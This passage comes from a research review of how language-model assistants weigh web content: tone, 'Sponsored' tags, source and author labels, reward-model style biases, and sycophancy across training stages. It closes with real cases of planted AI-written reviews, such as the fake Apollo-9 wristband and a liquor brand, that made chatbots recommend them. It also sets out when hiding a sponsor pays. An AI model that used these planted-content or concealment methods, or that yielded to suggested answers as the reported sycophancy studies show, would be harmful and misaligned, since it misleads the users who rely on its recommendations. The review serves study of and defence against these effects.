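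The size of that disadvantage is uncertain, because the hedged texts were extreme. In the published sample, a robot vacuum cleaner "might possibly deliver cleaning". The confident version says it "delivers exceptional cleaning", which is also sales talk, so confidence and sales talk weren't fully separated. The researchers checked 300 pairs by hand and found no unintended differences, but this pair seems to have one. In the older models that Wan and colleagues tested, making a text more confident did not help it.

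Even the strongest plausible effect of tone looks small compared with the effects in the last column of the table. Whether a text came first or second decided nearly every comparison. Relevance was just as decisive, with an odds ratio of 221 for GPT-5 and over 10,000 for each of the other models when one text was about the wrong product. Tone has the best chance to matter when two texts differ only in tone. On the real web, competing pages will also differ in price information, date and detail, and most of those factors had stronger effects than tone.

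### Results that point the other way

If models trust serious, impersonal prose, they should be less suspicious of celebrity gossip written like a wire report. Lai (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* In the main part of the study, four models judged from the text alone whether articles were real or fake. GPT-5.2 wrongly called 20.9% of genuine entertainment stories fake, compared with 12.1% of genuine hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a similar gap, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors with either kind.

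Lai then had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the genuine entertainment stories in the style of hard news, changing the facts as little as possible. DeepSeek labeled 10% of both the originals and the rewrites as fake. GPT-5.2 labeled 22% of the originals and 32% of the rewrites as fake. Its label changed from genuine to fake for seven stories and from fake to genuine for two.

With 50 articles, the rise for GPT-5.2 could easily be chance. If each changed verdict were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time. The verdicts also vary between runs. When Lai ran DeepSeek again on 249 real stories that it had called fake, with the same instructions and the randomness setting at zero, its verdict changed on 94 of them. The test makes it unlikely that a sober style removes most of a model's "fake" verdicts, but it doesn't show that the style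 increases them.

Lai's reading of the models' explanations suggests where the doubts came from. In about two thirds of 85 errors, the model objected that nobody could verify claims about private life, or treated entertainment journalism as unreliable. Changing the tone doesn't address either objection. Both apply less readily to claims about a jug, because laboratories can test it and models have no obvious bias against writing about kitchenware.

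Evidence on the other side includes a 2023 study by Wu, Guo and Hooi, cited by Lai, in which language models rewrote fake news in the style of reputable outlets. The rewriting lowered the accuracy score of leading fake-news detectors by up to 38%. But those detectors only sorted real news from fake, and a style that gets a text past them would not necessarily make an assistant prefer it to a rival source. The result fits the idea that neutral language mainly removes warning signs.

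In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) found that language models tended to choose less neutral text. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each repeatedly picked ten posts from sets of 100 drawn from a pool of 10,000 Twitter/X posts. Given only the posts' text, all three tended to choose longer, more negative and more opinionated posts.

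The task was to recommend posts, and recommending an angry post does not require believing it. The researchers also did not rewrite the posts, so opinionated language varied with subject matter. Under the plainest instruction, posts about news and social issues were 27.6 percentage points more common among the chosen posts than among the rest, and people who write about such issues tend to have opinions. Topic predicted the choices better than sentiment did. As one would expect, the preference was strongest when the researchers asked for controversial material.

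The study does rule out a general preference for neutral prose that models apply to whatever they read. An assistant answering a question about lead in tap water may well favor a sober source, but that preference would have to come from the task or the assistant's instructions.

### Why a rewrite can help after retrieval and still lose

Like most GEO experiments, nearly all of these skip the search step, which evaluates pages differently from the model. A search system compares the question with each page, using both the words they share and numerical summaries of their meaning. Suppose the Velmar's maker replaces "water filter jug" with "household filtration vessel" to sound more like a reference work. A model that reads the page will still understand it, but people who search for a water filter jug may no longer find it.

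For ConflictingQA, Wan and colleagues measured the longest run of words each text shared with its question. It averaged 2.41 words in texts with only contact details added, 2.15 after the objective rewrite and 1.97 after the technical one. The differences are small but in the expected direction, and sharing slightly shorter runs of words with the question may partly explain why the objective rewrite did poorly.

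*SAGEO Arena* (2026) restored the search step and concluded that findings from simpler tests "do not readily generalize to realistic settings". Its rewrites of body text made pages do somewhat worse in the search results and reduced their citations by 6%. The largest loss came between those two stages, at a second ranking step that sorts the candidates again before the model reads any. After that step, the rewritten pages were 16% less common in the top ten. Martinez adds that AutoGEO's rewrites could cause even larger losses when they changed only the body of a page.

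In *SAGEO Arena*, citations of rewritten pages fell by less than their presence in the top ten. If these are proportional changes and the model reads only the top ten, the rewritten pages it read were cited about 12% more often than before (0.94 / 0.84 ≈ 1.12), but their total citations fell because it read fewer of them. The rewrites used general optimization methods, not specifically neutral language, so the size of the effect may not carry over to tone.

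The advantage of a neutral tone is small enough that a drop in retrieval can cancel it. Suppose a neutral rewrite raises the share of contests a page wins from half to two thirds, which is about the edge neutral text had over promotional text with Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2. The page's chance of being cited, once retrieved, grows by a third. If the new wording also means the page is retrieved a quarter less often, its overall chance of being cited is unchanged, since 4/3 × 3/4 = 1.

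## Do models discount a source they are told is sponsored?

Language models that shop on someone's behalf choose a product less often when it carries a "Sponsored" tag. The drop is modest on an ordinary shop page but can be large when the model reads the same products as plain data. Researchers have mostly not tested whether models discount sponsored articles in the same way. This matters for covert persuasion because if models discount only content that is labeled as sponsored, sponsors have a reason to omit the label.

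### Tags in a mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). Each page showed eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four, for products such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. A model received a screenshot and an instruction to buy whichever product would suit a typical person.

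For each of eight product types, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products at random, and gave one of the remaining products an "Overall Pick" tag, which is the shop's own recommendation. They also randomly varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because they assigned the tags at random, better products were no more likely to be sponsored, so the experiment could isolate the effect of the tag.

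To estimate that effect, the researchers used a conditional logit, a statistical model that gives each product j on the page a score U_j:

P(j chosen) = exp(U_j) / sum of exp(U_k) over all eight products k

A tag adds a fixed amount, β, to a product's score, which multiplies the odds that the model chooses that product by exp(β). For GPT-4.1, the "Sponsored" tag had a β of −0.248, which multiplies the odds by about 0.78. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, the tag lowers that to 8.0%.

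In a second version, the models read the products as a text-only list of data, like the feed a shop might send to an AI agent. The table shows what happens to a product with a 10% chance of being chosen when it gets each tag:

| Model | "Sponsored", shop page | "Sponsored", data list | "Overall Pick", shop page | "Overall Pick", data list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 5.4% | 24.3% | 58.4% |
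| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 1.8% | 19.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 8.9% | 42.6% | 72.7% |

The "Sponsored" label had no statistically significant effect on Gemini in the data list, but Gemini had only 800 trials there, compared with 4,000 for the other models. In the other results, the label affected all the models in the same direction, but by very different amounts. Claude and GPT-4.1 reacted more strongly to the label in the list than on the page, possibly because the list gives sponsorship its own line next to the price, while the page shows it as a small tag in a screenshot.

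Allouah and colleagues also expressed the tags' effects as equivalent price changes. On the shop page, a seller would have to cut the price by 8% with Claude, 14% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini to offset the "Sponsored" tag. Applying the same formula to the data list gives a cut of about 23% for Claude and more than half for GPT-4.1.

The ads can still be worth buying, since sponsors pay for a better position. With Claude, a product that sells 10% of the time from the bottom row would sell about 25% of the time from the top row, even with the tag. With Gemini, the same move would raise it only to about 11%. When GPT-4.1 reads the data list, however, the tag lowers sales more than the better position raises them, so a product moved from last place to first with a tag would fall from 10% to about 5%.

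The researchers also tried telling the models that the user was price-sensitive and that position shouldn't influence them. On the shop page, the advantage of "Overall Pick" almost disappeared for Claude and GPT-4.1, but the penalty for "Sponsored" remained.

These models are from 2025. On a later poster about the project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and report, without giving figures, that both tags have effects in the same direction as before.

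Models react differently when the mention of sponsorship comes from the company running the assistant. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) found that ten open models recommended a sponsored, more expensive flight 46.9% of the time when the company's instructions hinted at the sponsorship. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models with no instruction to persuade described sponsored and unsponsored books in the same way, while models told to persuade sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

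A "sponsored" tag in a shop also gives a model much less reason to doubt the text than a "sponsored" label on an article does. The tag shows that the seller paid for the position, but sellers write their own descriptions whether they pay or not. The label shows that an interested party paid for the text itself. The ACES figures could therefore understate how much a sensible model would discount an advertorial.

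### Which source wins when the facts conflict

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether a claim's source has any effect on how models treat it, a broader question than whether they discount sponsored sources. The study used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

Each trial concerned an invented person, building, event or other subject. The model saw two tables that differed in a single fact, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose between the two versions. The tables kept writing style out of the comparison. The researchers attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user, and they invented all of these sources too. The measure of preference was:

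SP = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to the first table's version. If naming the sources raises P(A) from 50% to 58%, the first table's source has an advantage of 8 percentage points over the other.

All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one marked as having none. Overall, they preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals, with little difference between private people and social media users. Eleven of the models preferred both government sources and newspapers to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

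Repetition easily overturned this order. When the researchers set one government table against two identical tables from different social media users, all the models switched to the users' version, with an average shift of 34 points. Showing one user's table twice had nearly the same effect (30 points), although a second copy from the same person adds no evidence. But when both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. So the models responded mainly to the repeated text and much less to the number of people who supported it.

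Since the newspapers in this experiment were invented, the models preferred them for their names alone. If that carries over to real assistants, a sponsor who hides behind a plausible publication may avoid the penalty for advertising and also gain some of the weight that models give to institutions. It's hard to say how much, because the models couldn't look up the newspaper, both versions were equally plausible, and the main test gave them no way to decline to answer. But most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when Schuster and colleagues added that option. The experiment did not include a sponsorship label, so it can't show where a sponsored newspaper article would rank.

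### The same text under another author's name

*Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (Abolghasemi, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, reports a cleaner test of how much an author label matters. Three models answered questions from ten retrieved passages, only one of which contained the answer, and cited the passages they used. Each passage had a label identifying its author as a human or a language model. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the text.

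Labelling passages as written by a human or a machine changed the quality of the citations by 3 to 18 percentage points, and the models favoured passages labelled as human. In one test, humans had written every passage. Llama 3 gave 57.4% of its citations to the passage with the answer when that passage was labelled as human and the others as machine, but 45.7% when the labels were reversed. GPT-4's share fell less, from 69.1% to 65.8%.

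The preference persisted when ordinary first and last names replaced the word "Human". In that version, the share of correct citations differed by 2.8 to 13.1 points, depending on the model and the set of passages.

The labels changed the answers much less than they changed the citations. In the test with human-written passages, Llama 3 gave the correct answer 80.8% of the time with the favourable labels and 78.4% with the unfavourable ones, while GPT-4 did very slightly worse with the favourable ones. The effect on the answers may have been small because only one passage contained the answer, which left the models with little choice. A label can more easily change the answer when two passages disagree, as in the tests by Schuster and colleagues.

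The experiment shows that a few words about authorship can change how a model treats an otherwise identical text. However, the label said that a machine wrote the text, not that someone sponsored it, and all three models are old (the GPT-4 version dates from March 2023).

### When hiding the sponsor pays

Wen and colleagues argue that AI search rewards companies for concealing their commercial motives. If concealment works better than advertising openly, more companies will do it. They compare this to George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and offer a middling price for both, so owners of good cars stop selling. In AI search, honest advertisers would drop out or start concealing their motives too.

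The argument comes down to a short inequality. Let V be the value of an unlabelled article to its sponsor, and d the amount the sponsor loses by labelling it. Let p be the probability that someone exposes a hidden sponsorship, and D the cost to the sponsor if that happens. An honest label leaves the sponsor with V − d, and hiding leaves V − pD on average. Hiding therefore pays when:

pD < d, or p < d/D

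Suppose the Velmar water jug costs €60 and assistants bring in 10,000 sales a year. A "Sponsored" tag costs 14.3% of the price in the ACES estimate for GPT-4.1 on the shop page, or €8.58 a jug, so d is €85,800. If exposure would cost the manufacturer €1 million in fines and lost sales, hiding the sponsorship pays as long as the yearly chance of exposure is below 8.6%. At a 5% chance, hiding it costs €50,000 on average, which is €35,800 less than labeling it, but at 10% it costs €100,000, which is €14,200 more.

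The more heavily a model discounts labeled sources, the more a sponsor gains by hiding the sponsorship. If the model reacted as GPT-4.1 did to the data list, d would be about €321,000, and the manufacturer would gain from hiding the sponsorship unless the chance of exposure was above 32%.

The inequality also leaves out the sponsor's gain from seeming independent. If that gain is g, hiding the sponsorship benefits the sponsor when pD < d + g, and g may well be larger than d. With GPT-4.1, the "Overall Pick" tag on the ACES shop page made up for a 65% higher price, an effect more than four times as large as the "Sponsored" tag's penalty. A paid review that passes for a consumer group's verdict might get some of the benefit of an "Overall Pick" tag, although a shop's badge and an article's apparent author are different signals.

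Publishing more hidden placements may sway the model, but it also gives journalists and competitors more chances to discover the sponsorship. If ten placements each have an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

The evidence for this argument has a serious gap. Researchers have measured d in a shopping setting, but in a real shop the platform usually attaches the "Sponsored" tag and the seller can't remove it. Sponsors have much more control over labels on articles, reviews and reference entries, and the research discussed here doesn't measure d for those. Because the example applies a figure from one setting to another, it shows how the incentive works but not how strong it is.

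The argument also does not show that models should ignore labels. Ignoring them would reduce d to zero, but the model would then treat advertising as independent evidence.

### Does the penalty appear outside shopping?

In other settings, models do discount paid advice when the advice is short and the payment is obvious. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on invented scenarios about finance, property and medicine. In each, one of four people recommended an option and stood to gain one of four rewards for doing so. The model then judged how good the option was.

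The researchers compared these judgements with a mathematical account of how a rational listener would treat the advice. In it, the speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards:

R_joint = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

The speaker's benevolence, λ, ranges from 0, where the speaker cares only about the commission, to 1, where the speaker cares only about the listener's reward. A rational listener discounts a recommendation more when λ is low and the commission is high. Judgements by four large models without special training in reasoning followed this pattern closely, with correlations from 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.91 for GPT-4o. Models trained to reason at length followed it less closely, with correlations of about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

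The pattern nearly disappeared in real advertising. The researchers took the sponsored segments of 300 YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three of the models about the quality of each product. In separate conversations, they asked how trustworthy the channel was and how much it gained from the deal. Under the rational account, the quality ratings should have followed from the other two answers, but their correlations with the account's predictions ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

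Length may be part of the reason, since correlations were generally higher for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's correlation from about zero to 0.31 in the best case.

The YouTube experiment doesn't show whether models discount sponsored advice in general, because all 300 segments were sponsored and there were no unsponsored versions for comparison. A model that marked down every product by the same amount would be discounting sponsorship but would still show a low correlation. Incentives probably also varied less among real sponsorship deals than in the invented scenarios, which would weaken any correlation. The experiment does show that these models, all from 2024, didn't adjust their ratings sensibly from one sponsor to the next.

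### Does the label reach the model?

A model can use a sponsorship label to discount a source only if it receives the label. ACES ensured this by making the tag either visible in the screenshot or a separate entry in the data. On the open web, text extraction may drop a visible label, and some signs of sponsorship are not in the visible text. Wen and colleagues list several, including tracking codes in links, structured information about funding, and the markup that identifies a link as sponsored. Software that keeps only the visible text would discard all of these. There seems to be no published count of how often labels reach the model.

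Poor extraction also weakens the incentive to hide sponsorship. If a label reaches the model with probability s, an honest sponsor loses only sd on average, so hiding is better for the sponsor only when pD < sd. With s at 0.25, the jug manufacturer in the example would gain from hiding only if the chance of exposure was below about 2.1%. Disclosure does the manufacturer less harm only because the assistant treats its article like any other page three times out of four, and the person asking may never see the label either.

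## Does preference training make models easier to sway by style?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether preference training makes models easier to sway by style. Reward models favour certain surface features, most clearly the absence of hedging, and so do models that act as judges. But base models, which have had no preference training, already give more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Preference training therefore can't be the only reason models defer to some sources more than others.

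### The proposed mechanism

The argument that preference training makes models easier to sway has four steps:

1. Raters compare two answers and tend to choose the one that sounds balanced, confident and well sourced, since they can't check every claim.
2. The raters' choices show which answer won but not why, so the reward model gives credit for anything the winners have in common, including their style.
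3. Training towards high scores teaches the assistant to write in that style.
4. When the assistant reads a web page in the same style, it gives the page more weight than it would give the same facts in another style.

Reward models usually turn the difference between two answers' scores, r_A and r_B, into the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose two answers about the Velmar water jug contain the same facts, and raters choose the one without hedging 62% of the time. A reward model that fits this pattern scores the unhedged answer about 0.49 higher, because 1 / (1 + exp(−0.49)) = 0.62. The assistant can raise its score by that amount by dropping its hedges, even though the facts stay the same. The usual training formula also penalizes the assistant for drifting too far from its earlier version, which limits how much its style changes to increase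 the score.

Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO could teach the same habits, since it uses the same kind of data.

Step 4 needs separate evidence because a reward model scores the assistant's answers, not the pages they draw on. Training might still affect how the assistant reads those pages. The assistant may use the same internal features to write a good answer and to recognize a good source, or answers that borrow from polished pages may score higher, which would reinforce the borrowing. Neither has to happen, and the assistant could learn to write in a particular style without becoming more likely to believe sources written in it.

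*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found that the most persuasive models it tested, such as Mistral and Phi-3, were also among the easiest to persuade. That is weak evidence for step 4, because the models differed in much more than their preference training.

### What raters reward

Raters dislike hedging more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that phrases stressing certainty appeared slightly more often in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), while phrases expressing doubt counted against an answer. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with added certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. The Velmar entry contains neither "might" nor "definitely", so its style is close to that of the plain statements, which scored highest.

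People also favor answers with citations, sometimes even when the citations are irrelevant. *Search Arena* (2025) studied votes on answers from models that search the web and estimated how strongly each kind of citation predicted a vote. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, where 0 would mean no relationship. Researchers seem harder to sway with irrelevant citations. When they compared answers to scientific questions in *SciArena* (2025), they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed.

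Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, accounting for the answers' length and content. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Four language models judging the same answers rewarded variety more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, although they couldn't open the sources. More citations didn't help with the models either, and Skywork, the only one of the four trained as a reward model, marked answers down by 12.8 points for them.

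None of these studies measured whether raters reward balance, so that part of step 1 remains an assumption.

### How reward models exaggerate raters' tastes

A reward model can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model produced two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one of which exaggerated the feature. Three people, four reward models and three general-purpose models judged each pair.

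The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of the pairs overall, and on more than half of those testing jargon and vagueness. They came closest to human judgement on lists, which people also liked. Across the five features, the reward models tended to choose responses with more of the feature (an average correlation of +0.36), while people mildly disliked them (−0.12).

The training data explain part of this. When only one of two answers used jargon, the original raters chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labeled worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was on jargon and vagueness, while disagreement over lists and flattery rose slightly.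 Because changing the training data changed the bias, this is good evidence for step 2.

Newer reward models still penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.

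Length bias, however, has partly reversed. An older reward model in the test favoured long answers, but several newer ones sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. A bias found in one generation of reward models may therefore be absent or reversed in the next.

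### Models as judges of other people's writing

Judging is closer to step 4 than scoring an assistant's own answers, since the model has to evaluate text from somebody else. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, had six models review 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. Claude Opus 5 had rewritten each paper in a confident and a cautious version, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. The table shows how often each version got the higher score:

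| Reviewing model | Confident version higher | Cautious version higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% |

With an acceptance threshold of 4.5 out of 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version. Gemini showed the weakest preference for the confident versions, but its scores varied the most between repeated reviews of the same paper. Rewriting the papers to sound either more or less like a native English speaker's work made no significant difference with any model.

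Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, so the cautious versions differed far more from the originals. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. In another test with three models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three models' scores, while removing words that stress certainty significantly changed only Claude's.

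This agrees with the earlier results on hedged product reviews, but it doesn't show that preference training is the cause, because all six reviewers were fully trained models and none was compared with its base version.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with real, fabricated or no citations, using 220,564 prompts. Both real and fabricated citations raised the models' hallucination rates. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. This would be odd if models simply believed any claim with a citation, since believing a true claim would be correct. The journal's prestige and the author's apparent nationality made almost no difference.

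Models also favour answers labelled as coming from an expert. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models comparing pairs of answers preferred those attributed to an expert, followed by a human, a language model and an unknown author. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found the same order, and the models' written explanations almost never mentioned the label. Asking a model why it trusted a source may therefore not reveal what influenced it.

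### Do models prefer machine-written text?

A company that wants a neutral-sounding product page can have an assistant write it. If the first three steps of the mechanism hold, the assistant will write the page in a style that reward models score highly, even if the company knows nothing about reward models.

The keynote *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval* (Potthast, 2025) reported that language models favour machine-written over human-written text during retrieval. This would help a machine-written page before the assistant starts to write its answer, but a brief remark in a keynote is weak evidence for how large or general the preference is.

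Fein and colleagues found that reward models score answers partly by how closely the answers resemble the writing of particular language models. Resemblance sometimes raised the score and sometimes lowered it, so the researchers didn't find a general preference for machine-written text. The early GEO experiments also suggest there isn't one, because the gains depended heavily on the style even though a language model rewrote all the pages.

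Labels seem to have the opposite effect, since models favour text marked as human-written. A model could favour the features of machine-written prose and still rate the text lower when told that a machine wrote it. If so, publishers would have the same incentive to hide a page's machine authorship as they have to hide its sponsor.

### Base and tuned models compared

No published experiment seems to test the base and preference-trained versions of one model on the same slanted document. The closest experiments use a single sentence that suggests an answer instead of a document.

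Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five training lineages. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B". They then measured the push, which is how much of the model's lead for its own answer the claim removed:

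push = log(odds before the claim) − log(odds after the claim)

Counting changed answers can make a tuned model look harder to sway than its base model, even when a claim influences it more. A model switches to the claimed answer only if the claim divides the odds favouring the model's own answer over the claimed one by at least their starting value. Suppose a base model favours the right answer by 7 to 1 and a professor's wrong claim divides those odds by 10, so the model switches. If the tuned version starts at 400 to 1 and the claim divides its odds by 50, it still favours the right answer by 8 to 1.

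All the base models already ranked the sources in much the same order as their tuned versions. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, for each lineage and dataset, and the base and final models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the effect didn't depend on trust. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim.

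Later training increased the professor's influence in three lineages. In the base models, a professor's claim multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by roughly 3 compared with a bare mention. In the final versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it multiplied them by about 7 to 55, while in the models built on Llama 3.1 the effect stayed near the base level. The effect therefore depends on the training recipe, and it comes from a named source rather than a writing style.

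Two papers with overlapping authors show how much the test format matters. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues reported that four of five base models switched to a suggested wrong answer less than 5% as often as their tuned versions. They concluded that the tendency to switch comes largely from later training.

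In October, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that comparing base and tuned models in chat format can mislead. Four of six base models rarely answered correctly in that format even without a suggestion, so suggestions could change few correct answers. In plain text, base models often followed suggestions, and tuning made four of the six less likely to do so. Training a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, with no preference data, was enough to make it follow suggestions in chat format.

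The October paper also found that, in 12 of 13 tests, suggestions had more effect after the final stage of reinforcement learning. But this stage came after preference training and rewarded answers that software could check, so the result shows that a different kind of training can make models more suggestible. It doesn't support the claim about raters' tastes.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages through 741 versions and measured how readily each version gave up a moral verdict when a user disagreed. Most lineages did this before any assistant training, which then raised or lowered the flip rate by a median of 0.11. Assistant training had a clearer effect on which questions a model changed its verdict on. Where researchers could inspect the training stages, the version after preference training predicted most of the final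 model's pattern, and the base model predicted little. By analogy, preference training might change which styles sway a model even if it doesn't change how easily style sways the model on average, but nobody has checked.

### Other explanations

A neutral page can influence an assistant even if training hasn't taught the assistant to prefer neutral prose. Assistants that search the web often have instructions to rely on the text they retrieve. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which changing only the wording of the instruction affected how closely models followed the supplied text. An instruction to rely on retrieved text should increase the influence of an advertisement as much as that of a reference entry.

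Training can also change how well a model obeys an instruction to answer only from the passages it is given. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, gave this instruction to base and tuned versions of four small models, along with passages from Wikipedia. When the passages lacked the answer, the base version of Llama 2 more often answered correctly from memory, while the tuned version more often replied that the answer wasn't there. Following the instruction is desirable, but it would leave the model more exposed to a slanted page.

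Other training data may have the opposite effect. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that few examples in three common training sets require the model to use supplied text. It suggests that models learn to give such text less weight. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Goyal and colleagues showed that training a model on facts it already knows makes it rely more on memory.

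Pretraining may also make models easier to sway by style. Models learn from encyclopedias, among other texts, and may pick up that statements in an encyclopedic style tend to agree with other texts. The base models' ranking of professors and strangers shows that pretraining can teach a model about credibility, but none of these experiments tested encyclopedic prose.

The simplest explanation is relevance. A reference entry usually names its subject and answers the question in its first sentence, whereas an advertisement may open by describing a family's holiday. A model would then prefer the entry because it matches the question, whatever its tone.

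### How to test it

Researchers could separate these explanations by testing an open model whose developer has released the version from each training stage. Each version would read promotional, ordinary and neutral texts about the Velmar that contain the same facts, are the same length and match the question equally closely. Researchers would pair each text with an opposing one and test both orders. The prompts would have to be in plain text so that the base model could follow them. Researchers would measure push as well as changed answers.

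| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Preference training | the neutral text's advantage grows during the preference stage |
| Pretraining | the base model already shows the advantage |
| Instructions to rely on supplied text | the instruction strengthens all three texts about equally |
| Relevance | the advantage disappears once all texts match the question equally well |

Suppose preference training raises the neutral text's push from 1.2 to 1.9 and the ordinary text's from 1.0 to 1.3. The neutral text's advantage grows from 0.2 to 0.6. Since later training can increase the effect of every source, researchers should also compare the ratios, which here rise from 1.2 to about 1.5. If both pushes had doubled, the advantage would have doubled too, but the ratio would have stayed the same because the model would not have become more responsive to neutral prose relative to ordinary prose.

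A stronger version would train two copies of the same model, one on ordinary preference data and the other on data in which confident, well-referenced style no longer predicts which response is preferred. Bharadwaj and colleagues have shown how to build such data for other features. If the second copy gave neutral pages less of an advantage than the first did, that would be direct evidence for step 4.

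## Have commercial pages planted on the web changed what assistants recommend?

Planted pages have led assistants to recommend invented products and at least one obscure real brand, in some cases within hours. Most of the well-documented cases are demonstrations on subjects nobody else had written about, where getting noticed is much easier than in a crowded product category such as water jugs. Nobody seems to have measured how often real campaigns succeed, and none of the cases shows that a neutral tone made the pages work.

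### The wristband that didn't exist

Every 15 March, China's state television broadcasts a consumer-rights programme that exposes dishonest businesses. The 2026 programme featured the Apollo-9, a fitness wristband that doesn't exist. At the broadcaster's request, an industry insider used software sold openly on a Chinese shopping site to invent the product and its specifications, and spread AI-written reviews attributed to fictional customers and experts (China Media Project, 2026). Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband, and three days later several were. Caixin Global (2026) counts more than ten fake articles and two models that ranked the product highly, and calls its specifications impossible.

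TechRepublic's *China Probe* lists expert reviews, industry rankings and user feedback among the planted material, so the material imitated several kinds of source. The assistant supplied most of the neutral tone. The World Internet Conference (2026) describes the aim as turning promotions into the "seemingly neutral answers" that chatbots give.

According to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026), providers of this service promise clients a prominent place in AI answers for a fee. The demonstration shows that the method can work, but it doesn't confirm these sales claims in general, because television producers have no reason to count failed attempts.

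Two days after the broadcast, Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reported warnings from regulators and experts. A personal blog by aritang says that a video creator repeated the trick with another invented product the day after the broadcast, and the models again treated the product as real. Assistants now identify the Apollo-9 as a fake, but the blog attributes this to the news coverage, which has become the main material on the subject. If that is right, the assistants haven't become better at spotting planted reviews.

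The trade continued, but providers began describing it differently. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found in June that providers who used to offer to influence a model's answers now more often offer "source management" or more accurate brand recognition. The newspaper also describes a case involving a real product, an unknown liquor brand. The brand published articles on small websites that ranked it above Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous spirits, and several assistants then listed it among the top ten brands.

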